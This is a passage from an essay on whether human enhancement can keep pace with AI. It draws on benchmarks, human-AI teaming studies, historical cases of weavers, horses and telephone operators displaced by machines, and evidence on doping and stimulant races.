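Unlike the other methods, uploading might allow very fast improvement once it worked. An engineer could try a change on a copied mind in an afternoon and undo it if it went wrong. A surgeon can't do that with a living patient, nor can parents with a child. But for people hoping to keep up with AI, the time before the first upload matters most, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

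### The pace of AI

| Method | Best measured gain in healthy people | Time for a round of improvement | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | About 0.2 standard deviations | A decade or more for a new drug | More effort, little more ability |
| BCIs | None in quality of thought or work | Months for software, years for electrodes | Surgery and the speed of thought |
| Embryo selection | None yet; about 2.5 IQ points predicted in 2019 | 20 to 30 years | Few embryos, weak predictions, childhood |
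| Gene editing | None | 20 to 30 years | Tiny effects, risk of errors |
| Uploading | None | Unknown | Mapping and modelling a whole brain |

AI has improved much more quickly. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar progress inside the company. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share its agents completed without help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October.

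These percentages can't be compared exactly with IQ points or words per minute. A score on freelance projects also can't keep growing sixteenfold, because it can't exceed 100 per cent, and people are still ahead on most of the projects. But 13 months is a short time in medicine. It is about long enough to conceive and have a child, and a drug company would hardly have begun testing a new stimulant.

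Improvements to AI also spread more easily. Once a developer has trained a better model, it can run as many copies of the model as its computers can handle, whereas each enhanced person needs their own prescription or operation, or has to grow up with the enhancement. A failed experiment may injure a person, but with a model it usually just wastes computing time.

### The cyborg horse and its critics

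Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't be enhanced fast enough to keep up with AI, just as engineers couldn't have built a cyborg horse in time to race the Model T. So far, the measurements support their argument.

If Anyone Builds It makes a second argument, which would apply even if enhancement arrived on time. It imagines a person who can download experiences from the internet and control ten computers by thought. An AI might do the same things ten thousand times faster while controlling a million computers. Enhancing people to work more like machines is therefore of little use in competing with AI, which already works that way.

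The best reply to the argument about timing is that AI could speed up enhancement, and there are signs that it already has. MIT's *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay on neural interfaces, describes an experiment about a decade ago in which brain signals reanimated a leg. It credits the machine learning that decoded the signals rather than better electrodes, and attributes a growing share of later advances partly to AI. The improvement in speech implants is harder to attribute, because better software helped but Harrell's system also uses about twice as many electrodes as the 2023 team relied on.

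How much AI can help depends on how much of the work consists of research and how much consists of waiting:

total time = waiting + research/s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new implant needs six years of research and four years of surgery, recovery and checks for late side effects. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 4.6. If AI makes it a thousand times faster, the total is still slightly over 4. If a better method of embryo selection takes five years to develop and the embryos take 20 years to grow into adults, a tenfold speed-up in the research cuts the total from 25 years to 20.5.

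AI developers also have to wait for training runs to finish and factories to produce chips, but they don't have to wait for children to grow up. The reply works best for enhancements that can be tested quickly and reversed, such as better decoding software or a device worn outside the skull. Simulations might also shorten some medical trials, if they became good enough for regulators to trust.

A bolder version of the reply is that advanced AI could do a century of neuroscience in a few years. Perhaps it could, but such an AI would already have overtaken human neuroscientists, and people would be using its help to enhance themselves and catch up with it. This might go very well if the AI were aligned, but then people could also ask it to look after their interests and would have less need to compete.

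The analogy is incomplete, though, because people can use AI, whereas a horse couldn't drive a Model T. People may not have to match AI if a person and an AI together can do better than an AI alone.

### Chess teams and medical advice

Chess gave people reason to hope that they could stay relevant by working with computers. A year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both he and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, could consult a computer. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which positions each program should examine and which program to trust. Kasparov concluded that a good process mattered more than a strong player.

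The amateurs' advantage depended on the weaknesses of the programs they used. People could still improve the programs' play for several years after the programs overtook them, but chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one is nearly always making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, the best players now draw almost all their games.

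In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same effect in other kinds of work. They pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

Whether combining people with AI improved results depended on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent, but the two together were right only 69 per cent of the time. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. People who were better at the task were apparently also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Combinations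 also did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, though far fewer experiments tested creative tasks.

More recent medical trials fit this pattern. Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors to decide how to manage difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual reference sources, but no better than GPT-4 on its own. That model is several generations old, so a doctor would have to contribute more to improve on a current one.

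### When a person adds information and when only delay

Whether it helps to have a person check an AI's work depends on two kinds of intervention. The person can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. If the AI is right with probability p, and the person fixes a share c of its mistakes but wrongly overrules a share w of its correct answers, checking helps only when

c × (1 − p) > w × p

Suppose a doctor fixes 60 per cent of an AI's mistakes and overrules 3 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, her checking raises accuracy to 93.3 per cent. If a later model is right 98 per cent of the time, her checking lowers accuracy to 96.3 per cent. Her skill is the same, but she has fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to wrongly overrule. Her checking stops improving accuracy once the AI makes fewer than about 4.8 mistakes per hundred cases.

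Now suppose that, with an enhancement, she fixes 80 per cent of the AI's mistakes and overrules only 1 per cent of its correct answers. That would be a far larger improvement than any drug has produced, and she would stay useful until the AI made fewer than about 1.2 mistakes per hundred answers. If the AI's error rate halved every year, the enhancement would keep her useful for about two more years.

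Even a good checker takes time. If she spends ten minutes on each decision, she can approve at most 48 in an eight-hour day, however many the AI could make. The delay hardly matters for a treatment plan that will last for months, but an attack on a computer network may be over before she has read the first alert.

People have more to contribute when they know something the AI doesn't. A patient knows where it hurts and whether she would accept a weaker hand to avoid another operation. A better model can't work this out from textbooks, so her contribution needn't disappear as AI improves. She can contribute without thinking as well as the AI, but she has to communicate what she knows.

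Access to a capable AI doesn't always help people perform better. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to AI models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would. Many of those using the models left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answers. They could have typed the missing symptoms in a few seconds, so a faster connection to the computer would have helped little unless it also showed them which details mattered.

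## What happened when machines took over the work of weavers, horses and telephone operators

Weavers, farm horses and telephone operators all faced machines that could do their jobs long before chatbots existed, and historians have good records of what became of them. In each case it matters how fast the machine improved, what those it replaced did to compete, what they gave up in trying, and where they went afterwards.

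### How a slow loom beat a fast weaver

In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines filled Britain with cheap cotton yarn, which weavers made into cloth on hand looms in their own cottages. Merchants supplied the yarn and paid the weavers for each finished piece. Demand for weavers rose so fast that by the early 1800s they earned two or three times as much as a labourer, according to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016).

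A weaver makes cloth by sending a shuttle of yarn back and forth across the loom, and each crossing is called a pick. A good hand weaver made about 100 picks a minute but often had to stop to mend threads or set up the loom, so the average was about 65. Power looms took decades to become much faster than hand weavers.

| Date | Average picks a minute on one power loom |
|---|---|
| 1803 | 35 |
| By about 1820 | 65 |
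| 1822 | 76 |
| 1836 | 100 |
| 1842 | 130 |
| 1860 | 200 |

William Horrocks's loom of 1803 was only about half as fast as a good weaver, but factories could already make money with it. They could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a hand weaver worked about nine and a half, and they paid the women who minded it less than hand weavers earned. A new machine that stiffened the yarn with flour before weaving also saved so much time that one woman, with an assistant, could mind two looms. At 35 picks a minute each, two looms made about 50,000 picks in 12 hours, compared with about 37,000 a day for a hand weaver.

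The weavers' high pay also helped bring in the power loom. The price of cloth had to cover a hand weaver's earnings, and a factory could charge the same price without paying a hand weaver. Allen calculates that at the prices of 1800 to 1814, a loom had to make 38 picks a minute to earn its owner a 15 per cent return, enough to attract investors. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, a piece of cloth would have sold for 249 pence rather than 279, and the loom would have had to make about 64 picks a minute. Inventors took nearly 20 more years to reach that speed, and they learned a lot from running the slower looms. Allen thinks that without the weavers' years of high pay, nobody might have paid for the power loom.

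Ireland provides some evidence for this. By the 1840s, power looms had driven most of Britain's cotton hand weavers out of business, and the same looms could weave linen with small changes. But Ulster's linen makers still used hand weavers, who cost about a shilling a day. They began to buy power looms in the 1850s, after death and emigration during the Famine had made workers scarce and wages had risen.

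Enhancement could have a similar effect. An implant that made a surgeon more productive and much better paid would also increase the reward for building an AI that could replace her.

Enhancement probably would not have saved the weavers either. A drug that doubled a hand weaver's speed in 1803 would have raised it to 130 picks a minute. By 1822, a woman tending two power looms was making 152. The weaver would have stayed ahead for less than 20 years, even ignoring the factory's longer hours and lower wages.

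### What the weavers gave up

No such drug existed, so hand weavers competed by working longer for less. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) brings together the evidence on their pay and hours. By some accounts, weavers in the best years earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Average weekly earnings fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to about 8 in 1820 and just over 6 in 1830. A week's earnings bought over 60 per cent less food in the early 1820s than in about 1800. By the 1830s, weavers were reportedly working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

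The longer hours probably made things worse. One weaver who worked an extra day could make up some of the lost pay, but when 200,000 weavers did it, they put more cloth on the market and pushed the price down further. Shopkeepers who all open on Sundays have a similar problem, but the weavers also had to compete with a machine.

Power looms explain only part of the collapse in hand weavers' pay. Most of the fall came before 1820. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, when it had 240,000 hand weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so people kept joining an already overcrowded trade. Power looms became a much bigger threat after 1820, and Britain had at least 100,000 of them by 1833.

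Weavers could also stop competing with the factory and try to get a job in it, but the owners mostly wanted women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Children had worked at home too, winding yarn and checking the cloth for faults. But a family at home could choose when to stop for a meal, and "work did not prevent conversation or singing", as the historian E. P. Thompson put it. In a factory, the owner decided when people worked and how fast. Owners in the same area also had an understanding that they wouldn't hire anyone who had quit another owner's factory.

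The weavers therefore faced a dilemma much like the one critics of enhancement describe. They could stay at home and lose their income and free time, or take factory work, if they could get it, and lose their independence. Tens of thousands stayed at home, even after factory workers began to earn more than they did.

Historians disagree about why weavers stayed in their trade. David Landes attributed this to the obstinacy of people who would not give up their independence for better pay. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that this was part of the reason but think that most weavers had nowhere else to go. In 1820, factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, and no other industry was growing fast enough to take the rest. Wages in the wider economy hardly rose until the 1830s. New kinds of jobs, such as those in railways and heavy industry, became widespread only after about 1850, when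 a weaver who was 30 in 1806 would have been 74.

### Stronger horses and better tractors

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*. This decline came after owners had spent decades improving the animals. In the nineteenth century, American breeders imported Percherons, Clydesdales and other heavy European horses and crossed them with lighter local ones to produce animals that could pull more.

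Selective breeding of this kind was an early form of enhancement, though it was meant to benefit the owner and not the horse. Bigger horses ate more, and breeding them was slow. A mare carries a foal for about 11 months, and the foal needs another two or three years before it can do much work.

Tractors improved much faster. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes the first petrol models as "behemoths" that could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops, so farmers still needed horses. Henry Ford began to mass-produce a small tractor in 1917. The Farmall, which followed in 1924, could work among growing crops and power the equipment it pulled. In 1932, one company put rubber tyres on its new tractors, which made them better at hauling loads and let farmers drive them between distant fields. By 1938, 95 per cent of new American tractors had rubber tyres.

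Farmers gave up their horses gradually. In 1956, about a third of American farms still used a horse or mule for at least one day's work, but two-thirds of those farms used their animals on fewer than ten days that year.

A farm horse ate the crops from about three acres of land. American farmers used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915, and only 5 million in 1960. They used most of the freed land to produce food and fibre for people. Horses lost their food because farmers no longer had a reason to grow it for them, not because tractors competed for it. People without wages or property could likewise go hungry even if AI used none of the things they needed.

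Cheaper feed didn't save the horses either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors had reduced the demand for it. But a horse also needs a stable, a vet and somebody's time. Olmstead and Rhode's figures for 1944 work out at about 60 hours of care for each animal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a horse does $100 worth of work a year, eats $50 worth of feed and needs $30 worth of care, which leaves its owner $20. Then tractors halve both the price of feed and the value of the horse's work, while the cost of care stays the same. The horse now does $50 worth of work and costs $55 to keep, so the owner would do better without it.

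The same could happen to people if AI lowered their wages faster than it lowered the cost of what they need, such as housing.

Many horses seem to have lived out their lives and not been replaced. In 1940, only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to inspected slaughterhouses to be made into animal food, mostly for pets. By 1956, the share had risen to 49 per cent.

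### Are workers like horses?

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in the 1960s and raised the same fear in the early 1980s, when American unemployment passed 10 per cent. Unemployment then fell, and most economists now treat the comparison as a failed prediction.

But people had also predicted the end of the horse many times before it happened. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830. A railway opened between the two cities that year, and by 1833 only one coach was left. Yet the railways carried so many goods and passengers that horses had far more work taking them to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. A train could replace a horse only where there were rails, while cars, lorries and tractors could eventually replace it almost everywhere. So horses' long record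 of surviving new machines did not mean they would survive one that could do the whole job.

Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), an essay by the economist Brian Albrecht, argues against comparing workers to horses, which had no second industry to move into. When AI makes something cheaper, its buyers have money left over to spend elsewhere. If they spend it on restaurant meals or care for an elderly parent, some of it goes to workers. Something similar happened as factories made goods more cheaply and Americans began to spend more of their income on services, where workers get a larger share of each dollar.

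Albrecht argues that demand for human labour could fall to zero only if no dollar ever reached a human worker, including whoever delivered the product or cleaned the building where it was made. Suppose AI takes over all the work in 85 per cent of the economy. People spend the other 15 per cent on things such as surgery, therapy and live performance, and 30 per cent of that goes to workers. Workers would then receive at least

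0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5 per cent of all spending. If workers get 60 per cent today, their total pay would still rise as long as the economy grew more than about 13-fold.

The calculation depends on the 15 per cent, and the economist Philip Trammell, whose work Albrecht discusses, doubts that spending on human work would hold up. AI could keep inventing new things to buy, all of which would compete with therapists and concerts. Original Coca-Cola once had half of the soda market, but its share fell below a fifth as new drinks appeared, even though many people still liked it. Time is also limited, and someone who spends the evening at a concert can't spend it on entertainment made by AI.

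Albrecht replies that people seem to care who made a thing. In one set of experiments, people valued a picture more if others couldn't have it, by 44 per cent for human-made art but only 21 per cent for AI-made art. The experiments give a reason to expect some demand for human work to survive, but they are weak evidence of what buyers who have grown up with far better AI will want.

Zero is also a very strict test, because not even horses reached it. In 1956, horses and mules still ploughed about 9 per cent of the land that American farmers worked with ordinary ploughs. In 1999, the United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals. If workers' share of spending fell from 60 per cent to 4.5 per cent, it would fall proportionally further than the number of horses and mules did between 1920 and 1958. Economic growth saves the workers in Albrecht's example, but their small share of the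 economy would have to reach all of them, not just a few surgeons and musicians.

### The operators and the women who came after them

Telephone operators are a more encouraging example for people worried about AI. In 1920, most callers had to ask an operator to connect them, which she did by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women, held by about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born women with jobs. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was then the country's largest employer.

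The machine that replaced the operators, which let callers make their own connections by turning a dial, had been around since the 1890s. For years it was no better than an operator, and AT&T didn't start recommending it for big cities until 1917. Dial telephones made up 32 per cent of AT&T's network in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940, and the company didn't finish converting the network until 1978. But in any one place the change was sudden. After two or three years of preparation, engineers could switch over a whole exchange in a few minutes.

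Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these sudden changes to find out what happened to the women. They searched AT&T's records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the date each city got dial service. Then they used the census to compare how young women's jobs changed after that date with how they changed in cities of similar size that hadn't switched to dial. The timing was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town 10 miles away, didn't get it until 1939. The main comparison covers 2,845 small and medium-sized cities, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

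The number of young women working as operators dropped by 50 to 80 per cent straight away. But young women who reached working age after the change were just as likely to have a job as those in other cities. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs, which paid about as well, or worked in restaurants, which paid less. The youngest, aged 16 to 20, did slightly worse than those in their early twenties because more of them worked in restaurants.

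It is less obvious where the new jobs came from. Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new uses for young women who would otherwise have been operators. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Cheaper telephone calls can't have created the new jobs, because AT&T usually raised its prices when it introduced dialling.

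The women who already worked as operators did much worse. They were hard to trace because most changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that descendants had put online to find more than 27,000 of them in the next census. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators over 25 whose city had automated its exchanges were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all than operators elsewhere, after allowing for local conditions. Among operators of all ages who still worked, those from the automated cities were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. Some, especially the older ones, had left town.

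An operator could do very little to compete. Working faster or longer didn't help, because a switch could connect a local call without her. AT&T still needed people for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and it preferred experienced women for this more complicated work. So the operators mostly gave up their careers, and sometimes their home towns, but they didn't spend years working longer and longer hours as the weavers had.

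The recovery of later generations also had limits. In cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch to dialling. The effects also looked worse in cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly employed men. The wage records are too rough to rule out a 10 per cent fall in young women's pay. The switch to dialling eliminated only about 2 per cent of young women's jobs in each city, so other employers didn't have to absorb many people at once.

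### Call centres

Much of the operators' work has a modern equivalent in call centres, where AI can now answer many customers by itself. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. In the company's 70 quarterly figures, which go back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

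The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. So far the fall is much smaller than the operators' losses. But AI is changing faster than the dial telephone did, so we may not learn much about the next three years from the first three.

Unlike the telephone operators, call-centre workers can use the new machine themselves. In one large customer-support operation, workers with an AI assistant solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, according to a study that Economic Forces cites. That makes each worker more valuable, but it also lets an employer handle the same number of calls with about 13 per cent fewer people. Whether jobs disappear depends on how many more calls customers make, or how much more work companies send to call centres, when each call costs less.

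The Philippines' outsourcing industry, which includes call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the industry is still growing, though entry-level jobs are a worry. AI may be helping it grow. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can more easily hire people in other countries when machines make it easier to work across languages. An early AI tool that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. If this explains the growth, some of the Philippines' new jobs may have come from call centres in richer countries.

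People who leave call centres seem to be following roughly the same path as the operators. Revelio Labs found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who leave take other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. The operators' successors took office jobs too, but no machine could do a secretary's job then. AI can already do much office work, so former call-centre workers may soon have to compete with it again.

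### When the next job goes too

Before the weavers lost work to machines, the spinning machines that made yarn so cheap had taken work from women who spun by hand at home. Many of these women found new work in weaving, and after riots in 1779 the cotton workers stopped trying to keep spinning machines out. Others were less lucky, and Allen quotes a complaint from the 1820s that the loss of spinning had left women in the Cotswold villages with nothing to do. For those who switched to weaving, the work lasted only until the power loom arrived. The high pay that had drawn people into weaving was one of the reasons it arrived.

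Inventors needed decades to get from a good spinning machine to a good power loom, because the two did different things. An AI that can learn many jobs could move from one to the next much faster. If it could do every job as well as people and more cheaply, workers would have no equivalent of secretarial work to move into. They might still find work that people want only from other people, or they might have to accept whatever wages remained under full automation.

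In 1819, the politician and economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, after the weavers' pay had collapsed, he added a chapter to his main book to say that he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson quote a letter from the same year in which he wrote that if machinery "could do all the work that labor now does", nobody would need labour at all.

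Unlike horses, people can protect themselves by owning property and voting, but they don't always get these rights in time. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, many of them angry about what had happened to the weavers. The authorities broke up the meeting by force, an event now known as the Peterloo Massacre.

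Later in the nineteenth century, more British workers gained the vote, their unions grew stronger, and factories needed more workers. Acemoglu and Johnson think these changes helped raise wages and improve working conditions.

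## Do races to enhance become compulsory, and can they be stopped?

The hand-loom weavers reduced one another's pay and free time by working ever longer hours. People who enhance themselves because of AI could harm one another in the same way, even if none of them has any chance of beating AI.

### Who puts pressure on whom

Suppose two workers share a prize of 10, and a worker who enhances gives up things they value at 3, such as sleep or time with their children. If only one enhances, that worker takes the whole prize. The table shows one worker's share of the prize minus any loss from enhancing.

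| | Her rival doesn't enhance | Her rival enhances |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't enhance | 5 | 0 |
| She enhances | 7 | 2 |

Enhancing leaves her 2 better off whatever her rival does. The same is true for her rival, so both enhance and each gets 2, when each could have had 5 if neither had enhanced. If enhancing cost more than 5, half the prize, neither would enhance.

Now suppose an AI wins the prize whether or not the workers enhance. A worker who enhances loses 3 and one who doesn't loses nothing, so competition with an AI they can't beat doesn't compel workers to enhance.

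But AI may take jobs a few at a time, leaving people to compete for the rest. Suppose ten similar workers want jobs worth 10 each, and employers hire enhanced workers first, choosing at random among equals.

| Jobs left | Workers who enhance | Average result per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None, unless at least four already have | 8 |
| 5 | All ten | 2 |
| 2 | Six | 0.2 |
| 0 | None | 0 |

With eight jobs for ten workers, a worker who doesn't enhance has an 80 per cent chance of a job worth 10, so her chance is worth 8. Enhancing would guarantee her the job but leave her with 7, so she is better off not enhancing. With two jobs, six workers enhance and the other four drop out. The six give up 3 each, or 18 in total, competing for two jobs worth 20. In this invented example, the pressure to enhance grows as AI starts taking jobs, then disappears once none are left. People might still compete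 with each other for land or political office.

### Akerlof's rat race

The economist George Akerlof described a related trap in his 1976 paper *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race and Other Woeful Tales*. In his model, employers can't see how able a worker is, but they can see how fast she is willing to work. Able workers speed up so that employers don't mistake them for less able ones.

For example, suppose an able worker produces 10 units a day and a less able one produces 6. If equal numbers of each work on the same assembly line and share the output equally, everyone gets 8. Now suppose a second line runs faster but adds nothing to output, and its speed tires workers. For an able worker, the tiredness is as bad as losing 1 unit a day, and for a less able worker, it is as bad as losing 5. The able workers move to the fast line, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than 8. The others stay,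 because 10 − 5 = 5 is worse than the 6 they can earn among themselves. The able workers therefore take on the extra tiredness only to show that they are able.

Then a stimulant reduces the less able worker's cost of speed from 5 to 3. She could now get 7 on the fast line, so she joins it, and the able workers need an even faster line to distinguish themselves. Akerlof's model didn't include drugs, but it suggests a drug could lengthen everyone's working day without making anyone better at the job.

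Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor looked for this kind of rat race in two large American law firms in the 1990s. The firms treated long hours as a sign that a junior lawyer deserved to become a partner. When asked about a hypothetical 5 per cent rise in hourly pay, about two-thirds of the junior lawyers said they would rather work fewer hours than earn more. But any lawyer who alone asked for shorter hours would have looked less committed than their colleagues.

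### Did farming spread by force of competition?

According to Assadi, farming spread because farmers took land from hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

Archaeologists disagree about how much farming harmed people's health. Early farmers' skeletons often have more signs of infection and poor nutrition than those of earlier hunter-gatherers. But in 1992, James Wood and colleagues pointed out that disease takes time to mark a bone. A damaged skeleton may belong to someone strong enough to survive an illness that killed others quickly, so the population with more damaged skeletons could have been the healthier one. Height gives a partial check. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted,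 and found that early farmers were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than expected relative to earlier hunter-gatherers. This supports the view that early farmers grew up less healthy.

A practice can spread even if it makes people ill. Page and colleagues (2016) studied the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom still move from camp to camp while others have settled down. The settled women had more infections and lost more of their children, but they gave birth to so many more that they still raised larger families.

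It is less clear how many hunter-gatherers became farmers because they had to. DNA from ancient graves suggests that in Britain, around 4000 BC, farmers from the continent replaced most of the earlier population. That is selection, since the people who died out never adopted farming. Farming also spread slowly enough to leave some room for choice. After several centuries of growing cereals, many people in Britain seem to have largely given them up and gone back to gathering hazelnuts, though they kept their cattle. David Graeber and David Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that people elsewhere moved in and out of farming for thousands of years.

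Any band could plant crops. Its neighbours could easily see the fields, but no rule limited farming and no authority existed to enforce one. Farming is good evidence that competition can spread a way of life that makes people less healthy, but it shows little about whether an enforced limit would have worked.

### How many athletes dope?

Elite sport is closer to the two-worker game, because only one runner can win a race. If competition makes enhancement compulsory anywhere, it should do so in elite sport.

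Athletes have good reasons to lie about doping, so Rolf Ulrich and colleagues used a survey that hid what each person had admitted. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) covers 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar later that year. In this kind of survey, something only the athlete knows, such as a birthday, determines whether they answer a question about doping or a harmless one. A "yes" could be the answer to either question, so it doesn't incriminate anybody.

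The researchers can still work out what share of athletes have doped. Suppose two-thirds of athletes get the doping question, and the rest get a harmless question to which half the answers are "yes". If 46 out of 100 athletes answer "yes", about 17 were answering the harmless question. The other 29 are about 44 per cent of the 67 who got the doping question.

Ulrich and colleagues estimated that 43.6 per cent of athletes at the World Championships had doped in the past year, and 57.1 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games. The manuscript version, *Doping in elite sports assessed by randomized-response surveys*, gives minimums of 30 and 45 per cent after allowing for people who hadn't followed the instructions. Drug tests at the two events were positive for only 0.5 and 3.6 per cent, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

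A second survey at the same events produced much lower figures. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) analysed it in *Hidden figures*. Athletes read five statements and reported only how many were true. Four were about birthdays, each with an even chance of being true, and the fifth was about doping. The birthday statements should contribute two on average, so an average of 2.2 would mean about 20 per cent had doped. The estimates were 21.2 per cent at the World Championships and 10.6 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games, with wide margins of error.

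Petróczi and colleagues belong to a working group of the World Anti-Doping Agency, which might prefer a lower figure, but they give good reasons for caution about both surveys. Nearly a third of the answers at the World Championships appeared not to follow the second survey's instructions. When other researchers later gave both kinds of survey to the same people, the estimates of doping were 55.4 per cent from one and 12.8 per cent from the other. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, have since compared the two methods again.

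Even by the highest estimate, more than half the athletes at the World Championships competed without knowingly doping, so some people can refuse an enhancement and still reach the top of a very competitive field. But this is an average, and doping may be close to compulsory in some events and rare in others. Surveys of competitors also miss people who gave up the sport because they wouldn't take drugs. These surveys measured whether athletes had doped, not whether they had felt forced to.

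### What it takes to enforce a ban

In the two-worker game, enhancing brings a gain of 2. A ban deters a worker if

d × F > 2

where d is the chance of catching her and F is what she loses if caught. If the chance is one in three, a penalty of slightly more than 6 is enough. If it is one in 40, the penalty has to exceed 80, which is eight times the whole prize.

The figures from 2011 cover nearly all of that range. At the Pan-Arab Games, the lower survey estimate implies about three dopers for every positive test. At the World Championships, the lower estimate implies about 42 and the higher about 87. These ratios exaggerate how easily dopers escape detection, because the surveys covered a year while a test covers a much shorter period, and athletes take many tests in a career.

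Testers have tried to make doping easier to catch. Elite American athletes in the highest-risk group must name an hour each day when testers can find them, according to *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*. The study found that doping was no more common in high-risk sports than in others, and suggests that closer monitoring may be one reason. Testers also track each athlete's blood for suspicious changes. These records suggest that about 14 per cent of athletes dope, while 1 to 2 per cent of ordinary samples test positive.

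The people running the tests may also cheat. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials passed athletes' urine samples through a hole in the laboratory wall at night and replaced them with clean ones. The head of the laboratory, who took part in the scheme, revealed the details to the *New York Times* after leaving Russia. Russia lost medals, and for years its athletes could compete at the Olympics only under a neutral name.

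Anti-doping rules have only partly worked. They have probably kept doping well below what it would otherwise be, but it is hard to know by how much because no country has run the same competition with and without them.

### Pressure to take stimulants

Students and office workers can take stimulants with much less risk of being caught, because hardly anyone tests them. In 2011, Duke University began to treat unauthorised use of prescription drugs for academic work as cheating, but it had no practical way to tell who had taken a pill before an exam.

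There is some direct evidence that people feel pressure to use these drugs, though it isn't strong. When *Nature* polled 1,400 of its readers in 2008, one in five said they had taken drugs to improve their concentration or memory. A third said they would feel pressure to give such drugs to their children if other children at school were taking them. Readers chose whether to answer, so the poll may have attracted people already interested in the subject.

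Franke and colleagues (2013) surveyed more than 1,100 German surgeons. About 9 per cent admitted on an anonymous form to having used drugs to think better, and the figure was about 20 per cent when the survey used a method that hid individual answers. Surgeons who felt more pressure to perform were more likely to have used the drugs. In a survey of nearly 11,000 American college students, McCabe and colleagues (2005) found more stimulant misuse at colleges that were harder to get into. A race to enhance could explain both patterns, but so could ambition, since ambitious people may feel more pressure and also be more willing to take drugs.

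Many people take such drugs even when they have little to win. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* cites a survey of about 3,000 triathletes, most of them amateurs, in which 15.1 per cent had used drugs to improve their mental performance in the past year and 13 per cent had used banned drugs to improve their physical performance.

Since these drugs do little for a rested person's thinking, the race may be partly about appearances. A lawyer who uses them to stay awake until three in the morning looks committed even if her work is no better, and Akerlof's model explains why her colleagues might copy her.

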